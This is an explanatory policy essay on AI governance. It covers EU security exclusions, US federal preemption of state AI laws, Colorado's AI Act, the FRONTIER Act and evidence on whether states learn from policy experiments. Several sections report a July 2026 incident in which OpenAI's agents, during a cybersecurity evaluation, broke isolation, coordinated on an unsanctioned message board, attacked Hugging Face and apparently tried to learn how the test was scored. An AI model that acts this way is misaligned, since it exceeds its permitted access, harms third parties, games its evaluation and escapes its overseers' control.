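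Member states could use their own security powers to fill such gaps, and an Estonian court case gives some idea of how far they could go. In 2022 the Estonian company Elisa Eesti asked for permission to use hardware and software from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei in its mobile networks. The authorities judged Huawei a national security risk, and Elisa Eesti went to court. The case raises the question of whether such a power belongs to the member states alone or falls under EU law. MLex's *Denmark flags EU law fears over Estonian Huawei security dispute* (2026) reports that the Danish government saw possible consequences for its own telecoms security law.

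In March 2026, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised the Court that a state may exclude equipment because its manufacturer is a security risk (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-354/24*, 2026). She added that courts must be able to review the decision, which must be proportionate and rest on a specific assessment of the equipment and its use, not on general suspicion. Her opinion does not bind the Court.

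If the same reasoning applied to AI, France could keep a model with dangerous cyber capabilities out of its telephone networks or power stations, as long as it could defend its assessment in court. It might even be able to ban the model's sale in France, though that would be much harder to justify as proportionate. The 27 member states could then each reach a different conclusion about the same model, which the AI Act was supposed to prevent. A ban in one country would also do little to stop an attacker using the model from another.

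The Commission's AI Office can act against a model for the whole Union, but it may lack the information it needs to do so. A national agency is more likely to know that a hostile government is already using a model to attack hospitals. It need not tell the Commission, because Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a state withhold information when it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. Ćapeta noted that national authorities may use the EU's risk assessments when they make security decisions. The AI Office, however, gets information from an intelligence service only if a government volunteers it.

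## Federal preemption of state AI laws in the United States

Unlike the European Union, the US Congress could cover both AI products and national security in a single law, which could also preempt state law. By early December 2026, it had not passed such a law. States continued to legislate, while federal policymakers debated how much of that legislation to override.

### Express, field and conflict preemption

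Preemption occurs when a higher level of government's law displaces a lower level's law. In the United States, it is based on the constitutional rule that valid federal law prevails over state law.

Preemption is express when Congress specifies in a statute which state laws the statute displaces. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for instance, bars states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services". Even a clause this explicit leaves many state laws in force. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, notes that states kept their laws on damaged luggage, zoning around airports and the licensing of pilots.

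Field preemption does not require an express preemption clause. Courts infer it when federal rules are so pervasive that they leave no room for state ones, as with the safety of nuclear power plants. But in 1983 the Supreme Court let California stop approving new nuclear plants because it accepted that the state was concerned about the cost of dealing with the waste rather than radiation safety. If Congress occupied the field of AI training safety, a state could probably still reject a data centre because of its electricity use.

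Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Whether a court will find obstruction is hard to predict. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a car without an airbag sued the manufacturer under local law. Federal regulators had let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint so that airbags would be introduced gradually. The Court held that a local duty to install airbags would obstruct that plan.

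Congress also decides how far states may go beyond a federal rule. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so states may require employers to pay more. A ceiling stops states from going further than the federal rule, as the EU AI Act does to member states on most of the matters it covers.

### What Congress may not forbid, and what states may not reach

Congress can't preempt state laws by ordering states not to legislate on a subject. A 1992 federal statute barred states from authorising sports betting, which New Jersey wanted to allow. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down the statute under its rule against commandeering, holding that forbidding a legislature to pass a law is as much an order as requiring it to pass one. A valid preemption law must rest on one of Congress's own powers and regulate private actors rather than states.

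Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, take this to mean that Congress must set up a federal scheme for AI companies before it can preempt state laws. *Murphy* is probably a little more permissive than that. The Airline Deregulation Act is also worded as an order to states, but the Court accepted it because it gives airlines a right to set fares free of state control. Defenders of a ban on state AI laws with no accompanying federal rules would argue that it gave developers the same kind of right. Opponents would answer that the airlines' right is subject to federal constraints, and that a ban without federal rules is just an instruction to state legislatures. No court has had to choose between these readings for AI.

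Even when Congress has not legislated, courts read the Commerce Clause as forbidding state laws that discriminate against businesses from other states or that burden interstate trade far more than they benefit people locally. Ohio, for example, could not require safety tests only from Californian developers, but it could probably require them from everyone who sells a model in Ohio, even if developers then found it simplest to run the same tests for the whole country.

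The main authority on whether a state law's effects in other states make it invalid is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from animals kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. Producers argued that the ban in effect governed farms in Iowa. The Supreme Court upheld the ban, ruling that such effects alone do not make a state law invalid. A large state can therefore set terms that change a product nationwide, and opponents' usual remedy is an Act of Congress.

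### From the moratorium to Executive Order 14365

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing almost all state and local laws regulating AI, without providing federal rules to replace them. Bullock recounts that supporters in the Senate renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it to five years, exempted generally applicable laws, and tied it to federal broadband funding. The funding condition would have eased the problem under *Murphy*, since a state that can decline the money is not being commanded to comply. The Senate nevertheless voted 99–1 to remove the provision on 1 July 2025.

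Republicans tried again in November through the annual defence bill and failed. On 11 December, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14365* (2025) to weaken state AI laws without an act of Congress.

A president cannot preempt a state law by signing an order, but he can direct federal agencies. This order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states. It directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, was to explain when its own statute overrides a state AI law.

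None of these is as strong as a statute. The task force can win only by showing that a state law violates an existing federal rule. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), states among other things that state laws "sometimes impermissibly regulate beyond State borders", which is close to the argument that the pork producers lost. The funding condition is open to a different challenge. Congress sets the conditions on federal grants and must state them clearly, so a state could argue that a department had invented this one. But lawsuits are slow and states budget every year, so a legislature might drop a bill to protect its broadband money even if it expected to win in court.

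The FTC published its proposed statement in July 2026. The executive order's theory was that some state laws force developers to alter truthful outputs, which would deceive consumers and so break federal law. This claim of conflict preemption succeeds only if the FTC's statute forbids the altered output. Courts decide that for themselves, because since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling they no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

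In March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that again asked Congress to preempt state AI laws. The administration still needed Congress to enact a general preemption rule.

### Colorado's AI Act

The executive order's only example of a problematic state law is one that Colorado passed in May 2024. It was the country's first broad statute on AI in "consequential" decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, education and health care. It required developers to document their systems, and both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe this as a big step because courts usually impose liability for discrimination after it has happened, and mostly on the employer or landlord, whereas Colorado put duties on developers before anyone had used their products.

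Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations. It was due to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025 he called a special session to amend it, but legislators could not agree on amendments and postponed its effective date to 30 June 2026.

The executive order claimed that Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force models to give false results to avoid unequal outcomes. This could happen with some predictions, such as loan defaults. If two groups of borrowers default at different rates, a lender that had to approve them equally often might have to use less accurate forecasts. The claim fits poorly with a hiring tool that ranks women below equally qualified men, because correcting that tool makes it more accurate. American employers were already liable under federal law for some hiring methods that exclude one group without a good business reason.

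xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, then sued to stop the act, and the Justice Department went to court against it as well. In May 2026, weeks before the new start date, Colorado replaced it.

No employer ever had to comply with the 2024 version, so nobody knows how much discrimination it would have prevented or what it would have cost. People who favour state authority can say that a state fixed its own questionable law without help from Congress, although by then Colorado was also facing two powerful opponents in court and a threat to its federal funds. Polis's doubts predated these pressures and suggest that some revision was coming anyway, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the final one was Colorado's free choice.

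### How Congress treated earlier technologies

Fu and Phillips-Robins studied how Congress treated state law when other technologies were new. They found that when Congress preempted state laws, it was mostly for one of three reasons: to stop conflicting state laws from splitting a national industry, to restrain a single state that was setting policy for the whole country, or to use expertise that only the federal government had.

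Congress created a federal agency in 1958 to run the airspace under one system, after collisions between military and civilian aircraft flying under separate rules. Federal rules for food labels took longer. By the late 1980s, many states were considering their own rules, and manufacturers asked for a federal law because they feared having to meet different requirements in different states. Consumer advocates and state leaders worried that a federal law would be weak. Congress settled the matter by writing tough rules that states could enforce but not change.

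The dispute over car emissions ended in a compromise that is unusual in American law. California limited emissions first, in the early 1960s, and the industry argued that Los Angeles smog was a special case and that other states did not need similar limits. When New York and Pennsylvania began to consider limits too, the industry asked for a national standard instead. In 1967 Congress overrode state rules but let California apply for a waiver, and manufacturers found that they could work with two standards.

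Vermont is an example of a single state provoking Congress to preempt its law. In 2014 it required labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the requirement took effect in 2016, President Obama signed a law that replaced it with a much weaker federal one. Fu and Phillips-Robins don't think one state's law was enough by itself to provoke Congress. Experts broadly agreed that the food was safe, so many people thought the labels would mislead, and about half the states had similar bills or ballot measures pending.

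Nuclear power illustrates the third reason. Accidents in Idaho in 1961 and Michigan in 1966 added to pressure for a specialised regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear site, which few states could afford to do.

Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded from this record in September 2025 that broad preemption of AI laws was unnecessary for now. They thought the case for federal rules was strongest for the development of general-purpose models, and that transparency was a sensible place to start.

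Some of that has held up well. They observed that Congress rarely removes state law without replacing it, and the serious bills of 2026 all included federal duties. They also doubted that Colorado's act would survive there or spread to other states.

Some of their other judgments are now out of date. They wrote that state rules for developers were mostly still proposals, but California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on the most advanced models. They said the best time for Congress to act is after state laws have started to multiply but before they become entrenched, which fairly describes 2026. They also expected Congress to step in quickly if a state went too far, as it did with Vermont, but Congress has now spent more than a year on AI preemption without passing anything. Their history is about Congress, so it offers little guidance about a president who uses lawsuits and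 grants to get a similar result.

Bullock draws a stronger lesson from the similar history of electricity regulation, concluding that Congress should preempt narrow categories of state law one at a time, as it adopts federal rules for them. Cities regulated electricity at first, in the 1880s, because power stations could only serve customers a few miles away. States began to take over in 1907, and in 1935 Congress took over regulation of interstate wholesale sales and left retail sales to the states. Nobody in 1890 could have drawn that boundary, since it depended on transmission lines that did not exist yet. Bullock concedes that a polarised Congress may find it hard to legislate step by step. If a major AI law can pass only once in a decade, legislators will want to settle everything in it, even though they will know less then than they would later.

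### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), it would have made the main duties in the three states' frontier laws national. It would also have preempted state laws that specifically regulate the development of models, but not laws about what happens once a model is deployed. The preemption would have expired after three years, to force Congress to revisit the question.

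Critics thought the draft preempted too much state law and gave the federal government too little power. LawAI, a legal research institute, called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but said it should not pass without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

On 23 July the sponsors introduced a rewritten version, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), backed by three Republicans and three Democrats (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its duties increase with the size of the company. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every developer of such a model would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks. A developer with revenue above $50 million that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would have to follow a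 published safety plan and pay for a yearly audit. The largest developers would have to let a licensed private organisation examine their safety work continuously. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an imminent risk of catastrophe, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days.

Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would stop states and cities from imposing new requirements that developers disclose information about catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits of how they handle those risks, or report safety incidents. States would keep their general laws, rules for deployers, protections for children, and control over their own purchases. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers who broke the federal rules, much as states enforce food labeling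 rules. Because their participation would be voluntary, this does not count as commandeering.

The narrower clause won over some opponents. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft, now supports the bill, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

The bill still leaves gaps, because section 9 would preempt some state rules that the bill does not replace. If somebody stole a model trained with half of 10²⁶ operations, the bill would not require the company that trained it to report the theft. It seems that Ohio could not require a report either, because the bill's clause on incident reports applies to developers of AI models in general. A company that trained a very capable model on less than $1 billion of AI spending would face no federal audit, and no state could order one. The summary mentions a power for officials to raise these thresholds but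 none to lower them, so the gaps could widen.

Section 9 also doesn't seem to cover the state power with the largest spillovers, the power to limit how much compute a developer may use. The clause covers disclosures, audits, incident reports and approvals that a state requires before training. That would include a permit, but a flat limit on compute in Ohio is none of these. A developer challenging the limit might have to argue that it obstructs the purposes of Congress, as Honda argued about airbags.

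The Senate has been working on a stronger bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on talks among Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and would let the government block a release, subject to challenge in federal court. It would also override state AI laws, but in September the negotiators had not published any text, so people outside the talks could not tell which ones.

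| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Federal rules in their place | Expiry of the preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Nearly all laws that single out AI | None | Ten years, later five |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws that specifically regulate model development | Safety plans, incident reports, audits | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Duties in the same areas, plus emergency orders | None in section 9 |
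| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, extent unpublished | Duty of care, power to block a release | Unpublished |

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the text would follow, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. The revision moves towards a federal floor, which would let states add stricter rules. That makes the bill easier for Democrats and state governments to accept, but it takes away much of what the bill offered developers. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, industries in the past accepted federal regulation because they feared a multitude of state rules more, but under a floor developers could face both. Another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is still an outline, so its effect on state laws is unclear until its exact wording is available.

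Pending bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Democrats will control the next one. Bullock calculated in 2025 that Republicans needed seven Democratic senators to get a preemption law past a filibuster. From January, Democrats will decide what comes to a vote, and President Trump can veto what passes. A law would need to include something each side wants, and the obvious trade is a federal safety regime in exchange for a single national standard. Until such a law is enacted, state AI laws stand unless a court strikes them down.

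### California's suit against OpenAI

States can also act against a developer without passing a new law. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

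Members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act that same month. One of its sponsors, Erin Houchin, said in a statement published by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan that a leading AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment that week, and that such incidents should not be kept secret.

The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

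The spillover argument would not have predicted this. Hugging Face has users all over the world, so Californians bore only a small part of the harm, while OpenAI employs many people in San Francisco. A state in that position should be tempted to leave its local company alone. California's size, its elected attorney general, and the months of news coverage of the attack may have mattered. A smaller state with a single big developer might behave differently, and one lawsuit can't show which response is typical.

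If California wins, a court could order OpenAI to change how it tests its agents, and the change would apply to models that everyone uses. The objection to California making national policy by statute also applies to such an order, but none of the federal bills would clearly prevent it. The FRONTIER Act preserves laws that apply to everyone, so it would block a claim based on a state's own audit requirement but not one based on ordinary rules about carelessness or dangerous conduct.

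### The argument for a single national rule

Supporters of preemption start from the claim that AI development is one national market. This is largely true of general-purpose models. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that a model costs an enormous amount to train but little to provide to one more customer, and that each customer gets the same product. The claim is much less true of software that a company adapts to insurance in one state or to schools in another.

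The case for preemption also depends on state rules differing enough to be expensive, and the evidence for that is weaker. In November 2025 Bullock thought that the laws then in force placed no significant burden on developers or deployers. The newer laws on advanced models resemble one another, though CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills and foreign rules up to June 2026, finds disagreement over key definitions and scope. If two states define an incident differently, a developer has to fill in two forms, which is inconvenient but affordable for a company that spends billions on training. A start-up would struggle more with laws that applied to it, such as California's requirement to publish summaries of training data, which has no exemption for small developers.

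The complaint that one state governs the others holds regardless of what state laws cost. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, California can set terms for a model that Texans also use, though Texans can't vote for California's legislators. This objection is legitimate, but it also counts against a federal moratorium on state AI laws, which would have imposed the preferences of people who want no rules on every Californian who wants some.

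The result then depends on the federal rule that replaces the state ones. As the two-region example showed, a uniform rule that is too weak can be worse than local choice, but a federal rule can also be too strict. Fu and Phillips-Robins warn developers that critics blame the nuclear regulator and the Food and Drug Administration, both meant to bring uniformity, for slowing innovation far more than safety required.

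### The argument for state authority

States know more about the places where people use AI. They already license doctors, supervise insurers and run courts that hear discrimination cases, so they have officials who understand what goes wrong there. None of this helps them find out whether a model can assist in making a biological weapon. The federal government has classified knowledge about such weapons, and it can recruit specialists more easily. (Its main testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a budget of only $15 million when the June draft proposed raising it to $100 million.)

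States have also acted when Congress did not, which is a strong reason not to preempt their laws until Congress passes its own. After that, it is a good reason to keep the state laws only if the federal law is weak or nobody enforces it.

The fear of weak enforcement is reasonable, because an administration that dislikes a law can stop applying it. But states can guard against this without writing their own rules. The food-label law and the FRONTIER Act as introduced both let state officials enforce a common standard, so it would go unenforced only if all fifty state attorneys general also stopped enforcing it.

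Defenders of the states add that a bad state law does less damage than a bad federal one and is easier to repeal, and that other states can learn from it. Colorado's act fits the first two claims, since it was repealed before it applied to anyone. The argument is weaker when a state's rule makes a developer change a model for the whole country, because a bad rule then affects people in every state.

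### Rules for developers and rules for deployers

Together, these arguments favour federal rules for developers, once such rules exist, and state rules for deployers. Fu and Phillips-Robins suggest this division as a natural starting point, and both of Trahan and Obernolte's bills use some version of it. It works for the easy cases but is difficult to apply in at least three others.

One is a rule for deployers that changes the product. Suppose an employer in Columbus buys the Toronto firm's hiring tool, and Ohio requires employers to give reasons for each rejection. The duty falls on the employer, but if the tool can't produce reasons, the Toronto firm will have to add that feature or lose its customers in Ohio. A developer might object that Ohio is regulating it indirectly. The objection isn't very strong here, because the firm can add a setting for Ohio without changing the underlying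 model, and customers elsewhere need not use it. It would be much stronger if the firm had to train a different model to comply. How cheaply a company can vary its product from place to place may be a better guide than whether the statute addresses a developer or a deployer.

Another difficulty is that many companies both develop a model and deal with the public, as when a firm trains a model and runs a chatbot on it. California's law on marking AI-generated images and video could count as a rule about the service or as a rule about how companies build it, and the June draft would have preempted part of it. Colorado's original act placed duties on both developers and businesses that deal with the public. The June draft would probably have displaced some of the developers' duties. The FRONTIER Act would have left the whole Colorado act in place, because discrimination in hiring isn't a catastrophic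 risk.

The July attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, is the hardest case because there was no deployer in the usual sense. A state with authority only over deployment could not have prevented it. Under a strict division, the federal government alone would be responsible for preventing another such attack, and states could only sue afterwards under their general laws.

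## Whether federations learn from policy experiments

Defenders of state AI laws often add that other states can watch what happens and copy the laws that work. This claim, known as laboratory federalism, goes back to a 1932 Supreme Court case over an Oklahoma law that required a licence to make and sell ice. A newcomer could get a licence only where the existing supply was inadequate. According to Teaching American History's *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*, Ernest Liebmann, who had no licence, challenged the law as an arbitrary interference with his liberty. The Court sided with him, but Justice Louis Brandeis argued in dissent that a state should be free to "try novel social and economic experiments without risk to the rest of the country".

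The idea has a long history. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, note that it has been used in the Supreme Court to defend state choices on matters from physician-assisted suicide to jury procedure. But learning requires more than the freedom to experiment. Governments have to try different policies, and somebody has to measure their effects. The results then have to reach other governments undistorted, and those governments have to copy only what worked.

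In his famous sentence about states as laboratories, Brandeis addressed only their freedom to experiment. Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, point out that an experiment that poses no risk to the rest of the country may also bring it no benefit. They add that governments can learn from one another without belonging to a federation, since information crosses borders.

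### Why a region might wait for its neighbour

Suppose a region can try a new way of auditing hiring software. The trial costs 30 and has an even chance of working. A method that works is worth 100 to any region that uses it, and copying it is free. A region on its own expects to gain 50 for a cost of 30, so it runs the trial.

Now suppose an identical neighbour is already running a trial. If the neighbour's trial succeeds, the region can copy it. The region's own trial makes a difference only if the neighbour's fails and its own succeeds, which happens a quarter of the time. Its trial is therefore worth 25 to the region, less than it costs, so the region waits. But the neighbour could also copy a success, so the second trial would be worth 50 to the two of them together. Two trials would give them a combined net gain of 90, compared with 70 from one.

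The loss grows with the number of regions. The table shows the value of each additional trial when there are ten identical regions and every trial still costs 30.

| Trial | Worth to the region that runs it | Worth to all ten regions |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 500 |
| Second | 25 | 250 |
| Third | 12.5 | 125 |
| Fourth | 6.3 | 62.5 |
| Fifth | 3.1 | 31.3 |
| Sixth | 1.6 | 15.6 |

The ten regions would gain the most, about 819 net, by running five trials, but left to themselves they run one and gain 470.

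Elections can make waiting even more attractive, because an official whose trial fails may lose office, while one who waits can copy a neighbour's success at little risk. Rose-Ackerman's *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980) was the first to model how this discourages politicians from experimenting. Ambition might instead encourage experiments, since a governor can run for president on a successful programme. Strumpf's *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (2002) found that whether it does depends heavily on how one models the election, and that political motives may reduce experimentation.

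Strumpf mainly compares two regions that choose for themselves with a central government that must use one policy in both. The central government considers what a trial teaches every region, so it experiments more than the regions would on their own when they are similar or numerous. The regions may do better when there are several new policies to test. Each then learns more by trying something its neighbour hasn't tried, while the central government in his model can test only one policy at a time.

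This suggests that the temptation to wait depends on the kind of AI rule. A method for detecting bias in hiring software should work about as well in Michigan as in Ohio, so Michigan can wait for Ohio's results. Evidence that an AI tutor helps Spanish-speaking pupils in Texas is much less useful to Vermont, which would have to run its own trial.

### When some central control helps

In Callander and Harstad's model, regions choose which version of a policy to try as well as whether to try one, and this makes the problem worse. In the example of the two regions, if the neighbour's version fits so badly that a region would lose 20 by adopting it, the region's own trial is now worth 30, because a quarter of the time both trials succeed and it avoids that loss. This is just enough to make the region willing to run the trial. Each region therefore has a reason to design a policy that its neighbour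 would dislike, so that the neighbour runs its own trial. Both would be better off if each designed a policy that the other could use.

Central government can change this if everyone expects it to impose one region's policy on both later. A region without a success of its own might then have to adopt its neighbour's failed policy. Suppose a trial costs 25 and has a 30 percent chance of working. If the regions stay independent, both run trials only when adopting the other's version would leave each of them at least 44 worse off. If they expect a common policy, a loss of 27 is enough, so their versions can be more alike and more useful to each other. Callander and Harstad call this a policy tournament.

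The tournament leaves one region with a policy that suits it less well. In the two-region model, that can be worthwhile only if a trial is more likely to fail than to succeed. The condition is much stricter with more regions, because central control can come out ahead only if a trial's chance of success is below one divided by the number of regions. That means below 2 percent for the fifty American states and below 4 percent for the EU's 27 members. Few legislators would vote for a policy so unlikely to succeed, so the model gives only weak support for replacing state experiments with a federal rule in a large federation.

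Payments between regions work better. Callander and Harstad find that independent regions can reach the best possible outcome if regions that copy a policy pay the region that developed it, and the payment is the right size. Central control never reaches that outcome, because it forces one policy on every region. A federal grant could have a similar effect to these payments. In the first example, a grant of slightly more than 5 would persuade the second region to run a trial worth 50 to the two regions together.

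### Do American states copy what works?

States certainly copy each other's laws, but it is harder to establish whether they do so because a policy worked. According to Strumpf, ten states reproduced California's Fair Trade Law of 1931 word for word, including two serious typographical errors.

The best-known evidence that federations learn from policy experiments comes from Volden (2006), *States as Policy Laboratories*, which studied changes to the Children's Health Insurance Program between 1998 and 2001. States ran their own versions of the programme, with different income limits, benefits, waiting periods and charges. Volden compared states in pairs, year by year, and counted an imitation whenever one state adopted a feature that the other had the year before (Gilardi and Füglister 2008, *Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States*). States were more likely to come to resemble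 those with successful programmes. The link was strongest for changes that cut costs and for changes made by legislatures rather than agencies.

But states can grow more alike without copying each other. If every state is moving towards the same policy for its own reasons, the slower ones will appear to imitate the faster ones. *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?* (2009) shows that the usual way of comparing pairs of states tends to overstate imitation severely for this reason. This bias alone would not produce the link Volden found between success and imitation, unless successful states also tended to move early, but it leaves the amount of real learning in doubt. Children's health insurance is also an easy policy to learn about, because states can count insured children.

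DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, took a much broader sample of 602 policies that states adopted between the 1950s and 2020. For each state that had not yet adopted a policy, they measured whether the states that had were unusually concentrated among its neighbours, among states with similar populations and economies, or among states with similar politics. Until 2000, the best predictor was geography. Since then it has been party control. In the 2010s, a state with a 5 percent chance of adopting a policy in a given year would have had a chance of about 7 percent if nearby states had taken it up unusually often. If states under the same party's control had done so, its chance would have been about 9 percent. (This applies where one party holds the governorship and both chambers.)

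Voters' opinions explain little of this. When DellaVigna and Kim added data on migration between states and surveys of what voters in each state wanted, the effect of geography fell by more than a third, but the effect of party control hardly changed. They also found that since 1990, when one party has gained full control of a state, the chance of the state adopting a policy favoured by that party's states has risen by about 2 percentage points, whereas before 1990 there was no such effect.

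After the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that states must have a real choice about expanding Medicaid, the federal government still offered to pay the whole cost for newly eligible people until 2016 and 90 percent afterwards. Republican-leaning states had more residents who stood to benefit, yet they expanded later or not at all. When Medicaid began in 1966, by contrast, a state's voting record did not predict how soon it joined. The explainer *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) suggests that states might similarly imitate others under the same party on cannabis, gun ownership, voter identification and abortion.

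None of this proves that states ignore results. A Democratic legislator may trust evidence from another Democratic state more, and may learn from it. But when DellaVigna and Kim used published economic research to classify some of the policies as effective or ineffective, they found that party influenced the spread of both kinds. Policies have also spread faster since 2000, which leaves less time to find out what they do.

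Governments don't always learn from their own results either. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Elizabeth Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that American city departments had run with a national "nudge unit". Most tested changes to the wording or design of letters and other messages, which cost little to keep. The cities kept a tested version in only 27 percent of cases, and the strength of the evidence made little difference. Whether the city already sent the message mattered more. Cities kept the new version 67 percent of the time when the trial had changed an existing message, but only 12 percent of the time when the message was new.

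### China's central experiments

China's central government avoids part of the free-rider problem by organising experiments itself. A ministry announces a policy, selects provinces, cities or counties to try it, and later decides whether to extend it nationwide. Strumpf's assumption that a central government can use only one policy at a time doesn't hold there. Wang and Yang used 19,812 government documents to reconstruct 633 of these experiments between 1980 and 2020 (*Policy Experimentation in China*, 2021), and found that about 54 percent became national policy.

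In 80.7 percent of the experiments, the trial sites were richer on average than other places. Some of that could be chance, but even under a conservative test, about half of the experiments had unrepresentative sites, although China's planning commission had said that sites should be fairly representative. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the bias to politics, since officials hoping for promotion sought out experiments and ministers favoured places where they had connections.

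Local governments also tried harder during a trial. They spent almost 5 percent more in the policy's area, and there was no such increase when the policy went national. Ministries could still have learned a good deal by allowing for this extra effort, but they did not fully do so. A policy was more likely to go national if a trial site received a windfall from land sales during the experiment, although the windfall had nothing to do with how good the policy was. After the national launch, places that resembled the trial sites benefited more than the rest.

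American states seem to suffer less from this bias. DellaVigna and Kim found that larger and richer states were no more likely to be the first to adopt a policy. California was first most often, but small Connecticut was also among the leaders, and Texas and Florida were in the middle. The federal Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation plans trials in advance, as Chinese ministries do. It tests new ways of paying for health care in selected places and evaluates them, and the government can then extend them nationwide or end them. A federal government that ran trials of AI policies could avoid the Chinese biases by choosing trial sites by lottery, giving them no more money than other places would later get, and publishing all the results.

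### AI laws as experiments

American AI policy is varied. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report in *Regulating AI* that the number of state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024. They also found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 of those had published reports. The reports focused more on benefits than risks, and their discussion of risks was often cursory. Committees can forecast a law's effects, but no one can measure them until the law has been in force for some time. Colorado's original act never took effect, and New York City's law on hiring tools is one of the few that have been in force for several years.

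California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office must publish an anonymised summary of those reports every year, starting in January 2027. So the law provides for measurement, but as of December 2026 the first official figures have not been published.

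Incident counts will be hard to interpret. If the number of reported incidents rises in the second year, developers may have become more careless or just more honest. The July attack by OpenAI's agents happened while SB 53 was in force, but that is weak evidence about whether the law works, since its main purpose is to make safety practices public. A better measure might be whether developers found and fixed more problems after they had to describe their methods, which incident counts don't measure.

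New York's RAISE Act is the obvious case of one state following another. The legislature passed its own version in June 2025, before California's SB 53 became law. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill much closer to SB 53, and signed it in December 2025. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, so New York could not have been copying a success. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so it has no outcomes yet either.

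The policy spread roughly as DellaVigna and Kim would have expected. They simulated the spread of an imaginary law that began in California. It spread mainly through the West under the patterns of the 1990s, and to Oregon, Washington and the politically similar states of the Northeast under those of the 2010s. But one law is weak evidence, and New York had its own reasons to legislate. Hochul's changes spared developers two quite different regimes, but they also removed the most interesting comparison, between a state that required disclosure and one that could forbid a release. The two states' rules still differ in some ways, including the deadline for reporting an incident, which is normally 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

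Utah comes closer to running policy experiments. Under a 2024 law, its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs a regulatory sandbox, in which it can relax state rules for a company for a limited time in return for safeguards and information about how the product performs. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose software renews routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the software could act alone.

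That does measure an outcome, how often a doctor would have decided differently. It doesn't measure whether patients stay healthier, which would require comparing them with similar patients whose doctors handled the renewals. The sample is also small for detecting rare mistakes. If doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2 percent. And because companies volunteer for the sandbox, Utah is probably testing products whose makers are confident in them and will take extra care during the trial, much as ambitious Chinese officials did.

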